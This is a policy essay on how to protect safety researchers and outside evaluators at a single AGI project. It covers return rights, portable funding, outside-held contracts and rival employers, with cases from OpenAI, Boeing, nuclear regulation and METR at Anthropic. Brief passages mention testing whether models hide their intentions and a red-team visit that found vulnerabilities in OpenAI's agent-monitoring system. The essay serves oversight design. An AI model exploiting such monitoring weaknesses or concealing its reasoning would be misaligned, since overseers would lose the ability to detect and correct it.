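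A US federal employee can transfer to an international organization to which the United States belongs, such as the World Health Organization. If her agency agrees to the transfer, she has a legal right to return to her old job or one of similar pay and seniority, and the agency must take her back within 30 days of her application. The statute does not make this right depend on why the outside job ended. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies lend staff to and borrow staff from universities, state governments and some nonprofits. The National Science Foundation uses it to borrow professors, who help decide which research proposals to fund. Many universities also let their tenured staff take unpaid leave to work in government or industry.

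| | Who pays her while she is away | How long she can be away | How the right lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to an international organization | The organization pays her salary; her agency keeps paying its share of her pension and insurance | Five years, which the agency can extend to eight | She overstays, or applies more than 90 days after leaving |
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | The two employers agree on how to share the cost | Two years, extendable to four | Her home employer stops employing her |
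| University leave | The outside employer | Usually one or two years | She overstays |

Some of these rules could already apply to an AGI project. If the project were an international body like Intelsat, an American official who joined it from a government testing institute might be able to return within eight years, even after a quarrel. If it were a federal agency, a university could lend it a professor for up to four years. Neither scheme would cover a private company running the project under contract, or help someone hired straight from a doctorate or from a rival company that no longer exists. A statute would have to give these people a right to a post and name the body that owed it.

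A right to return to an outside post can expire before the job ends, as Henry Kissinger's did. He took leave from Harvard to join the White House in January 1969, and when the leave ran out two years later, he gave up his professorship to remain national security adviser. A professor on similar leave at an AGI project would be most independent in her first two years and would then have to choose between the project and her professorship, possibly just before the most dangerous models arrived. It would be better if the guarantee began on the day she left the project. She would then have, say, two years of guaranteed work whenever she left, and wouldn't need to leave early to keep the right.

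The right is also only as secure as the body that owes it. In 2025 the American government dismantled its foreign aid agency, USAID, and dismissed nearly all of its staff. Anyone promised a job there would have lost that guarantee. A testing institute that depended on the same government as the AGI project could disappear just as quickly. Joseph Rotblat could return to a British university that the Manhattan Project did not control.

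In the invented example, a guaranteed post worth 70 at an evaluator lowers the researcher's threshold from 12 to 6, or from 21 to 9 if the project has kept her on her old pay. The gain can be larger if she fears leaving on bad terms, which would cut her outside option to 10 and raise the threshold to 18. If the post is guaranteed whatever the project says about her, the threshold is still 6.

Much depends on that condition. If the project can void the right by finding that she broke a rule, the right rewards her for staying silent. She could still resign quietly and take the post at 70, which lets her bargain for better terms and makes her job at the project worth 90. But if she objects and the project dismisses her for misconduct, she drops from 90 to 10. Her threshold is then 0.3 × 80, or 24, which is worse than having no guarantee. Even if the project's finding stood only half the time,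 the threshold would be 15.

### OpenAI in November 2023

The most dramatic case of guaranteed jobs shifting power inside an AI developer came from a company's hurried offer, and it did not favour oversight. A nonprofit board then controlled OpenAI, and its members owed their duty to the mission that AGI should benefit humanity, not to investors. On Friday, 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company.

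Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, supplied its computing power and held a licence to its technology. Early on Monday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team there. The same day, OpenAI's staff published a letter threatening to join them unless the board reinstated the two men and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had positions for every OpenAI employee. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman the previous Friday. On Tuesday, Microsoft's chief technology officer said the jobs would match their existing pay.

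The board agreed that night to reinstate Altman as chief executive. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him, Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board. Whether they were right to dismiss him is still disputed. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board reported in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concern about product safety. Toner has since said that Altman repeatedly withheld information from the board.

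Microsoft's offer had removed most of what each employee stood to lose. Someone who expected the same salary, colleagues and technology at Microsoft had a job rent close to zero, so signing carried little risk. The offer was also open to everyone, which solved much of the free-rider problem. Staff could see the whole team moving and did not want to be left behind at a shell. Many also had a financial reason to sign, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion, and a collapse would have wiped out the sale. Some may have signed because nearly everyone around them had. Many probably never wanted to work for Microsoft, but the threat worked without their having to go.

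A guaranteed post gave staff power, and they used it against the board meant to oversee the company. Staff can use that power for any cause. Most people at an AI developer build, sell or support its products, so if the guarantee covers all of them, it strengthens whatever the majority wants. Hastings-Woodhouse's board, which could refuse to let a project train its next model, might face the same kind of letter.

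With a single project there would be no Microsoft to make the offer. But a president who wanted to override a cautious board could promise the whole staff jobs in a new agency with the same computers, with much the same effect. This would be harder if the guarantee covered only people whose job is to find and report dangers, and if the guaranteed posts were at organizations that don't train frontier models, so that staff who left together could not rebuild the project under a new name. A promise of two years at an evaluator might give a safety researcher most of what she wanted, but it would be of little use to a capabilities engineer.

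### Money that moves with the researcher

Portable funding lets her choose where to work, because her salary and research money go wherever she does, whereas a post ties her to the body that provides it. The largest working example is in biomedical science, where the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity, describes its approach as funding "people, not projects". It employs several hundred scientists, called investigators, who keep their laboratories at their own universities. Appointments last seven years, and recent ones are worth around $10 million in total. The Institute can renew an appointment after a review, and it gradually winds down support for investigators it does not renew. An investigator can usually take the appointment to another university if the Institute approves.

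*Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, compared Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) investigators with similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary government grants. It estimated that an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39 percent and of papers in the most-cited one percent by 96 percent. The investigators also had more flops, which suggests that they took bigger risks. Because the Institute chose them, the comparison can't fully separate the effect of its funding from its skill at picking scientists. Still, scientists who don't have to justify each project to a sponsor seem to try things that a sponsor would turn down. A safety researcher who wanted to investigate a danger that her managers thought imaginary would need the same freedom.

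Most grants are less portable than they look. The US National Institutes of Health award nearly all of theirs to the university, so a scientist who moves usually needs the old university to give the grant up, and a hostile employer could delay this. The European Research Council lets its grant-holders, some of whom receive €2.5 million over five years, move the money to any host in a participating country. The European arrangement is much better for a scientist in a dispute with her employer, because she does not need the employer's goodwill to move her grant.

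Portable money also protects biologists because there are many universities. If one dean objects to an HHMI investigator's results, other universities will give her a laboratory, and her grant can replace any equipment she leaves behind. An AGI project's newest model is available only at that project. No grant would buy a copy, and training an equivalent would cost far more than any fellowship provides, even if the law allowed it. A foundation could pay a dismissed researcher's full salary for ten years, but she could still be limited to studying models the project had stopped using.

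Suppose a generous fellowship without access to the project's models is worth 45 to her, compared with 30 for leaving the field and 70 for a post at an evaluator that has access. After renegotiation her job is worth 77.5, and the threshold is 9.75. The fellowship gives her well under half of the improvement that the evaluator's post would. A larger fellowship could close the gap for a researcher who cares mainly about pay, but probably not for one who joined the project to influence its decisions.

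### What a right of access would need

Researchers outside the companies already study unreleased models, but only with the companies' permission, which a single project could withdraw. Several American proposals would write parts of this access into law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any use, including internal use. Most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. The White House has also told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. None of this gives anything to an individual who leaves, but it establishes that outsiders can enter a developer's premises and test its models there.

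A right to model access for researchers who leave would have to cover the models that the project uses internally, because access to released models alone would leave them in the same position as any customer. They would also need to do more than type questions. Finding out whether a model hides its intentions can require reading the reasoning it writes before answering, comparing versions from different stages of training, or retraining a copy to see whether a bad habit comes back. This takes computing power, so the right would have to include an allowance of it.

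The project would have reason to worry about theft of its model weights. It could protect them by letting the researcher work only on its own machines, in a secure room, and logging everything she did. But the logs would show her managers, or former managers, which danger she was looking for. To prevent this, a separate custodian, such as a government testing institute, could hold the logs and open them only if there were signs of theft.

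Her clearance is the most likely point of failure. If the project's managers could revoke it, they could end her access without breaking the promise. Someone outside the project would have to decide whether to revoke it, with the safeguards that William Greene lacked, and she would keep her access until that decision unless there was evidence that she was a spy. She would also need to be able to report her findings to a body that had to reply by a deadline, such as a regulator or the project's board.

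The law does not yet treat loss of access as retaliation the way it treats loss of a job. Sayidali and colleagues raise this problem for unpaid testers, and AIWI also finds that the Senate bill leaves evaluators unprotected. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended "safe harbors", which legally protect outside evaluators who test a system in good faith. A safe harbor keeps a company from suing a tester but doesn't oblige it to give the tester access. An access right would have to both prevent lawsuits and require access.

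Any government would find it hard to give a recently dismissed and probably angry employee free access to the most dangerous software in the world. Giving access to the evaluator that hires her would be easier to defend, since the evaluator could vet her and take responsibility for her conduct. But the evaluator might send someone less controversial, particularly if it had to meet the project's managers every week. A compromise would be to give the evaluator access and forbid the project to reject individual members of the evaluator's staff without convincing an outside judge.

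### Cost, abuse and who qualifies

The salaries would be small compared with the cost of training frontier models. Suppose a project employs 300 safety researchers, each guaranteed post lasts two years, and each costs $500,000 a year. If 5 percent of the researchers leave each year, about 30 people hold such posts at any time, at a cost of $15 million a year. But the guarantee also has to hold in the worst year, when one reckless decision drives many people out together. If all 300 left at once, the salaries would total $300 million over two years, more than all the funding LawZero announced in September. A fund would need that sum in reserve, or a government's firm promise to supply it. The computing allowance could cost more than the salaries.

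Whoever provides the money will be tempted to control it. The project is the obvious payer because it creates the need, and it could pay a fixed charge into an independent trust for each safety researcher it hires. It should pay in advance, because if it owed the money only when someone left, it would have a reason to contest each claim and would hold the relevant documents.

Some people would abuse the right. In the invented example with pay kept at 100, slacking saves a researcher effort worth 5 to her but carries a one-in-ten chance that the project catches and dismisses her. Without a guaranteed post, dismissal would lose her 70, so her expected loss from slacking is 7 and she is better off working hard. With a guaranteed post, she would lose only 30, so the expected loss falls to 3 and she is better off slacking. The project could respond by watching its staff more closely, but that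 is unpleasant and makes it easier to identify those who complain. A lower salary in the guaranteed post would restore some of the incentive to work hard, but it would also raise the threshold for objecting.

The rule that requires the fewest judgements is to give the post to every safety researcher who leaves, for any reason, unless an arbitrator outside the project finds serious misconduct, such as theft or sabotage. The project should have to prove its case, and the researcher should keep the post until it does. If the project could deny the post to people it dismissed for bad work, it could describe its critics as bad workers. Requiring a safety report first would encourage opportunistic reports. Giving the post to nearly everyone would mean paying some lazy researchers for two years, but that is probably acceptable because it would cost a few million dollars in a project that spends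 billions.

Deciding who counts as safety staff would also cause problems. California's definition of "covered employee" is already unclear, and managers who wanted fewer people to qualify could give safety work to engineers with other job titles. The trust could keep the list itself and let staff apply to join it. It should take applications when people start work, because a researcher who had to apply in the middle of a dispute would reveal her plans. If only some safety staff had the right, the project would also have a reason to hire people without it.

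### Who would use it first

Hirschman's warning about easy exit applies strongly here, because the people most likely to take a guaranteed post are those who worry most about the project, and they also object most. In the invented example, the researcher who values her influence at 20 would, without a guaranteed post, quit only over a decision that made her job worth at least 50 less to her. With a guaranteed post worth 70, she would quit over a decision that made her job, which is worth 100 to her, worth 30 less. A series of moderately bad decisions could therefore empty the safety team of its critics, even though each of them made a reasonable choice. Their replacements might be content with what the project was doing, and the project could still show visitors a full safety team.

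The guarantee could also bring critics into the project, and nobody knows whether it would draw in more people than it lets out. Some people would take the job only if they were guaranteed a way back. A professor who distrusts the project, for example, might join for three years if she knew she could keep working on its models afterwards.

The terms can encourage researchers to object before they leave. The trust could require a researcher to put her objection in writing first, and the project to answer it within a month. If she doesn't want to leave, the answer may give her a reason to stay. She should also be able to return to the project within the two years if its leaders or its policy change, an option baseball's players didn't have when they came back from Mexico. Since her right to an outside post would not expire while she stayed, she could finish making her case before leaving.

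## Employment contracts held by government or another outside body

Until a researcher uses her guaranteed post, the project's managers still set her pay, choose her assignments and decide whether to keep her. A contract held by an outside body would take most of those decisions away from them before any dispute began. She would work on the project's models with its staff, but the outside body would employ and pay her, and only it could dismiss her.

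### Which of an employer's powers matter

Dismissal is the central threat in the bargaining model, so the power to dismiss is the most important one to transfer to the outside body. That transfer isn't enough on its own, because the project still has to control who enters its buildings and uses its computers. If it can exclude a researcher at will, the contract protects little besides her income, since she loses her influence when she loses access.

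A manager who can't dismiss a critic can punish her more slowly, by giving her a poor review, holding back a raise, or putting her near the top of the next layoff list. A project that hires its own critics can choose gentle ones and never need to punish anybody. The daily assignment of work is the hardest power to move to an outside body, because someone on site has to decide when a test can use the computers. The outside body can still insist on a list of things its people must be shown.

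Who sets each person's pay matters more than where the money comes from. American nuclear plants fund most of their regulator's budget through fees, but they don't choose the inspectors or set their salaries.

In the invented example, the researcher who values her influence at 20 had a job worth 80 as the project's employee. She stood to lose 50 if dismissed, and her threshold was 15. If an outside body instead pays her the same salary whether or not the project lets her in, and the project shuts out three in ten objectors, she risks only her influence and her threshold falls to 0.3 × 20, or 6. If the outside body dismisses her in half the cases where the project shuts her out, the threshold is 10.5. If it always does, the contract leaves her threshold at 15.

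### The Gujarat experiment

The best test of changing who pays an inspector comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there that could pollute heavily have had to file a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the plant's emissions, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors. Some charged as little as $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the readings, so they were presumably not taking all of them.

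*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. About half of them (233, according to 3ie, an organization that supports evaluations of development programmes) moved to a new audit system. A random draw assigned each plant its auditor. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit. An independent agency rechecked a random fifth of the readings on unannounced visits. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy, as measured by the rechecks.

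Under the old system, readings clustered suspiciously just below the legal limit, and 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within it. The new system cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Plants then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings are spread), and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants risked the most from an accurate reading.

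Some audit firms worked in both groups of plants at the same time and reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. The old system's safeguards did not achieve much while the plants chose and paid their auditors. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

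Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts together, so they can't tell how much each contributed. They suggest that auditors may have been more honest partly because they now had well-paid work to lose, as in Shapiro and Stiglitz's model. For a safety researcher, this would reverse the effect of a job rent, which would now encourage her to report dangers. Suppose an outside team rechecks one in five of her results, and her outside employer dismisses her if she has left out a danger. She would lose 0.2 × 50, or 10, on average by hiding it, and 6 by reporting it. She would therefore report even a small worry in which she had no personal stake.

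The comparison with emissions testing in Gujarat has limits. A second laboratory can measure the same chimney, but two honest teams may disagree about whether a model is deceptive, which makes a cover-up harder to recognize. Rechecking results at an AGI project would also require another team with the same access. Honest readings in Gujarat had consequences because the regulator could close a plant.

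### Boeing's certification staff

The United States moved in the opposite direction in certifying airliners. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it has long let some of the manufacturer's engineers approve designs on its behalf. Boeing always paid its engineers who did this work, but for decades the FAA appointed each of them and they dealt directly with its specialists. A 2005 rule allowed the FAA to delegate the work to companies instead of individuals. Boeing adopted this system in 2009 and began appointing the engineers itself, as "authorized representatives". They now answered to Boeing managers, who dealt with the FAA for them.

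Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people in all, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published its investigation in September 2020, having obtained a survey that Boeing ran in 2016 while the aircraft was being certified. Among the authorized representatives who responded, 39 percent had perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software misfired in a simulator, and had called the outcome catastrophic. Some authorized representatives knew about this but did not tell the FAA.

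No comparable survey exists from before 2009, so the figures can't show that the change in appointments caused the pressure. Boeing could also have pressured its engineers through their pay under the old system. But an engineer who dealt with an FAA specialist every week could tell someone outside the company about it, and that specialist would notice if he disappeared from the project. The committee also criticized the FAA, whose managers had overruled their own technical experts after Boeing objected, a problem that putting every certification engineer on the FAA's payroll would not have solved.

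In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each new representative and to assign the representatives advisers from its own staff. Boeing also reorganized how the representatives were managed. In February 2024 an expert panel requested by Congress concluded that the reorganization had reduced but not eliminated opportunities for retaliation, citing the representatives' salaries and furlough rankings. A safety researcher would be in much the same position if an outside body approved their appointment but the project decided their raises.

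### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose dissent panels Hastings-Woodhouse took as a model, comes much closer to a contract held fully by an outside body. It stations at least two inspectors at each operating nuclear power plant. The practice began in the late 1970s and spread after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The Commission hires, pays, promotes and dismisses the inspectors. Its rules require the plant to give them an office and the same immediate access as regular employees, and forbid plant staff to warn one another that an inspector is coming. The inspectors may not own shares in the companies they regulate.

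An inspector who works at a plant for years will probably make friends there, and may start to see its problems as the managers do. The Commission therefore limits each inspector to seven years at a site. Gujarat had a stricter limit, which failed because the plant still hired the next auditor. Rotation seems useful mainly where inspectors are already independent.

A single AGI project could not easily copy the rule. The Commission can move an inspector among more than fifty sites without ending her career. A safety researcher who reached her limit at the only project would have to leave frontier work, and the public would lose one of the few people able to judge it. As the limit approached, she would also start thinking about her next employer. A guaranteed post at an evaluator would ease that concern.

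Resident inspectors have missed serious dangers. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole nearly through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, although inspectors had been working at the plant throughout. The previous autumn, the Commission's staff had considered ordering an early shutdown to look for damage, but they let the plant run into February. The Commission's inspector general concluded that they did so largely to spare the operator the cost. The inspectors' contracts gave the operator no control over their careers, but their superiors still worried about the operator's finances.

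### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies began to admit resident outside evaluators in 2026. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged every frontier company to match Anthropic's promise of permanent access for outside evaluators. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work. Anthropic also uses SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's criteria for independence exclude evaluators who hold shares in the company they evaluate.

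The evaluators work for METR, not Anthropic. METR is funded mainly by donations and has accepted no money from AI companies or from employees of frontier developers, though the companies let it use their models for free. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that the terms cover six METR researchers. They have company laptops, desks in Anthropic's offices, and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, privileged legal communications and details of model architecture. METR may publicly dispute a redaction if it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

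The first results show the arrangement's value and limits. METR devoted the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to Anthropic from mid-August to the end of October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide margin of error. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

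On the same day, METR published a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An Anthropic employee who reached that conclusion would normally have needed permission to publish it.

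METR had weaker terms earlier in the year. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies could withdraw at any point for any reason, and METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. The terms improved within months, but the companies still grant them. At a single project, state secrecy would replace the fear of helping domestic competitors as a ground for redaction, and it would probably cover much broader categories of information.

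OpenAI has also promised to host outside auditors, but METR's visits there have so far been shorter. METR's *Updates* describe an October visit in which one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents and found a number of new vulnerabilities. Visitors like these rely on the company's own employees to explain what they are looking at. Tomek Korbak, for example, was an OpenAI employee when he dealt with METR for the company.

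A month before the METR team's arrival was announced, Gyges (2026) answered the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with a flat no. Gyges argues that METR has too few people, that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives them, and that METR is not really independent. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that rules for accountants would force many METR staff to step aside.

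Ties between outside evaluators and the frontier companies are hard to avoid in a field of perhaps a thousand people. Most people who know how to test frontier models learned at those companies or from someone who did, and an evaluator that hired none of them would be independent but easily fooled. METR's technical staff, for example, now includes Joe Benton, formerly of Anthropic. Money can at least ease the shortage of staff, and METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August.

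The objection about revocable authority is stronger, and only a law would answer it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) includes embedded evaluators among five elements of the federal legislation he would like to see. The essay also gives a reason to doubt that a single project would let evaluators in voluntarily. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. This pressure depends on competition for staff, and a single project would have no competitor to lose them to.

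The table compares the arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the inspector | Who pays the inspector | Who can end the inspector's work on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The plant |
| Gujarat, new system | A random draw | A central pool | The regulator |
| Boeing before 2009 | The FAA | Boeing | The FAA or Boeing |
| Boeing from 2009 | Boeing | Boeing | Mainly Boeing |
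| Nuclear plants | The Commission | The Commission | The Commission |
| METR at Anthropic | METR, which Anthropic selected | METR, from donations | METR or Anthropic |

Anthropic has no more control over the pay and promotion of METR's staff than a nuclear plant has over those of its inspectors. But a plant that locked its inspectors out could lose its operating licence, while Anthropic could end METR's access and suffer only bad publicity.

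### When one government is on both sides

In all of these cases, inspectors answer to a different authority than the people they inspect. But if the US government ran the AGI project, a researcher employed by another agency and the project's director would both ultimately work for the president.

Recent events show what a president can do with that position. In January 2025 Donald Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate waste and misconduct inside federal agencies. In September a judge ruled that he had broken the law by not notifying Congress, but did not reinstate them. In August he dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after it published weak employment figures, and accused her, without evidence, of rigging them. That summer the Environmental Protection Agency also put about 140 lower-ranking employees on leave after they signed a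 public letter of dissent, and later dismissed several of them.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to license reactors faster, and in June he removed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause. The commission's resident inspectors stayed at their plants, and nobody has shown that they became less strict. But the commission's independence had rested partly on the belief that a president could remove commissioners only for misconduct or neglect. The Supreme Court weakened that belief the same year, when it let the president keep dismissed members of other independent agencies out of office while their lawsuits continued.

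One part of a government can sometimes check another. The inspector general who criticized the Commission over Davis-Besse worked inside the Commission. Agencies often disagree, and a researcher employed by a separate agency would be fairly safe in an ordinary dispute about a test result in which the White House took no interest. She would have the least protection in a dispute over whether to delay the project, when she would need it most.

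Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that a government-run project would need more than standard government oversight. Her design adds an internal audit function and a risk monitoring team, separate from the people who manage the risks, that estimates the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint. Both would report to a board with legal authority from Congress. Separating these duties within the project is worth doing, but it leaves open who could dismiss someone for giving an estimate that others considered too high.

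### The Yakimetz case

The United Nations has long had to deal with staff whose careers depend on someone outside the organization. Its Charter forbids staff to take instructions from any government, but during the Cold War the Soviet Union usually sent its nationals there on secondment, lending them for a fixed period and expecting them back.

Vladimir Yakimetz joined the UN in 1977 as a translator and later worked on planning its programmes. In February 1983 he applied for asylum in the United States and resigned from his positions with the Soviet government. The UN put him on paid leave and told him to stay out of its building. His superiors valued his work and wanted to keep him, but the UN let his contract expire that December. It reasoned that he was on loan from the Soviet government and that it could not extend the loan without that government's consent.

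Yakimetz pointed out that the General Assembly had promised staff with five years of good service "every reasonable consideration" for a permanent career. The UN's own tribunal rejected his claim in 1984. In May 1987 the International Court of Justice advised, by eleven votes to three, that the tribunal had made no error of law concerning the Charter. The Court reviewed the tribunal's law and did not decide whether Yakimetz deserved the job. It also did not say that a government may recall a UN official whenever it likes.

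Although the UN had signed his contract and paid his salary, his prospects there ended when he broke with the government that had lent him. Depending on a lender in this way could help or hurt a safety researcher. If an independent body lends her to the project and guarantees her return, it will keep a strong influence over her career whatever the project's managers think of her, which is the purpose of the arrangement. If the lender is another department of the government that runs the project, she will know that her next post depends on officials who want the project to succeed. She would formally have two employers, but neither would be likely to keep her if the other objected.

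### Who else could hold the contract

When the executive branch runs the project, the legislature is the obvious alternative employer for safety researchers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending, works for the US Congress. Its head serves a single fifteen-year term, and only Congress can remove him. In 2025 the agency turned away a team from Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, saying that the GAO was not part of the executive branch. A president would find it hard to fire or pressure a safety researcher on the GAO's staff.

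Her powers would be limited for the same reason. In Bowsher v. Synar (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not let the head of the GAO carry out budget cuts, because an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws. She could therefore report that a safety case was unsound, but a law that let her block the training run would probably fail in court. She might also struggle to get access. In 2002 a judge dismissed the GAO's suit against Vice President Dick Cheney for the records of an energy task force, and intelligence agencies have often resisted its auditors. Congress can also lose interest. In 1995 it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on science since the 1970s.

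The president would have less power over a foreign ally that employed safety researchers. The British group at Los Alamos, which included Joseph Rotblat, worked inside an American project without depending on it for their careers. But the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs came with the same group, and the Americans had relied largely on British vetting. Because of cases like his, an AGI project might reasonably refuse staff it had not vetted itself, which would give it back control over their clearance. In 1946 Congress passed a law that ended most sharing of nuclear secrets, even with Britain. An ally could therefore keep paying a researcher but could not guarantee her access to the project. It would have more leverage in a consortium like the one Forethought modelled on Intelsat, where partner governments could make a set number of safety posts a condition of joining.

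Universities offer tenure, and the United States has often run secret work through them. At Los Alamos, the best-known example, the University of California held the operating contract from 1943 and had most of the civilian scientists on its payroll. But the Army decided what they worked on and whether they could see secrets, and the university was barely involved. Employment by an outside body does not protect scientists if that body is unwilling to use its powers.

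Professors have done better when they advised a project without belonging to it. The JASON group, mostly university scientists, has studied secret technical questions for the American government since 1960. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, stopped funding the group after it refused to accept members DARPA had picked, and another Pentagon office soon took over the funding. When the Pentagon ended its contract with JASON in 2019, the agency responsible for nuclear weapons gave it a new one. JASON kept control over its membership because its members had other jobs and because more than one part of the government wanted its advice. Universities are more exposed to government pressure than they look. In April 2025 the Trump administration froze over $2 billion in research funding for Harvard after the university refused demands about how it governed itself. A judge ruled against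 the freeze in September.

Nonprofits don't answer to a president, but they do depend on donors, who in this field often made their money in AI. Transluce, which also evaluates AI systems, is unusually open about this. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32 percent of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6 percent from OpenAI employees, all as unconditional donations. Transluce accepts no funding that gives a donor control over its findings, and it keeps anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer away from evaluations of that developer. If a state project absorbed the companies, some of these donors would become its employees, and others would no longer have a frontier company as a source of wealth. Nonprofits would also need much better security. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models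 and had later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a project guarding AGI from foreign spies would ask about the breach.

The best holder of the contracts depends on who runs the project. If a private company were the only developer, a federal agency could employ the company's safety inspectors, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission employs inspectors at nuclear plants, and could stop work as well as report on it. If the executive branch ran the project, the contracts would be safer with the Government Accountability Office or a similar body, although its staff would have to persuade Congress to act.

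### The next job

An outside body can also lose influence over a researcher who hopes the project will hire her. Most federal salaries are capped a little below $200,000, far less than AI companies pay, so a project that kept paying private-sector salaries would tempt researchers to leave government.

In the invented example, the researcher with an outside-held contract has a job worth 80 and a threshold of 6. Suppose a job at the project, with the old salary of 100 and the same influence, would be worth 120 to her, and she has a one-in-five chance of an offer if she stays on good terms with its managers. That chance is worth 0.2 × (120 − 80), or 8. If an objection would end it, her threshold rises to 14, almost the 15 she would have faced as the project's own employee. This can happen without any threat, and the outside body may never notice.

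A rule could forbid the project from hiring anyone who had assessed it in the previous three years. In an industry of several companies, such a ban restricts a researcher fairly little, because she can inspect one company and later work for another. If there is only one project, the ban keeps her from working for the only frontier employer, and good people may refuse the inspector's job as a result. The outside body would have to pay well enough, and offer a long enough career, that she wouldn't need to work for the project afterwards.

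## Keeping more than one employer around a single project

An inspector barred from joining the project would have another potential employer if a second organization also worked on frontier models. Return rights, portable funding and outside-held contracts all leave the single employer in place. A government could instead divide the work among several employers, as the United States did with nuclear weapons.

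### A second weapons laboratory

Los Alamos designed every American nuclear weapon until 1952, when the government opened a second design laboratory at Livermore, California. The physicist Edward Teller thought Los Alamos was doing too little to develop a hydrogen bomb and helped persuade Congress to create a competitor. The National Academies report *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) gives another reason for a second group of designers, that it made everyone less likely to share the same blind spots.

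Livermore's first few designs failed in tests in 1953 and 1954, but by 1955 its weapons were working. The two laboratories competed in more than 50 formal design contests during the Cold War. According to *Warhead politics*, an MIT thesis on their rivalry, they took different approaches partly because of an informal rule against duplicating each other's work.

A second employer helps anyone who disagrees with the first, including people who think it is too cautious. The dissatisfied scientist who gained most from Livermore was Teller, who wanted a more powerful weapon sooner, though nobody founded the lab to protect dissenters.

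### How the laboratories check each other

The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, so Los Alamos and Livermore rely on computer simulations to judge whether old warheads still work. The two laboratories use different programs and different physical models of plutonium. If their results agree, both have more reason to trust them, and if not, they look for the cause.

Each year the directors of the two laboratories must assess every warhead in their charge. Since 2008, each director has been able to ask a team at the other laboratory to examine particular issues. That team uses its own models and reports directly to the director who asked. He uses its findings and his own designers' reply in writing his assessment. The law also requires a "red team" to challenge the designers' assumptions, made up of experts from both laboratories and from Sandia, which makes the non-nuclear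 parts.

The National Academies committee judged these reviews healthy on the whole. It looked for problems they had missed and found no clear example. This is only mildly reassuring, because without test explosions a mistake that both laboratories made could stay hidden for years. The committee did find cases where insiders had been too close to their own work. At Sandia, for example, a reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment caught a mathematical error in a safety system that internal reviews had missed.

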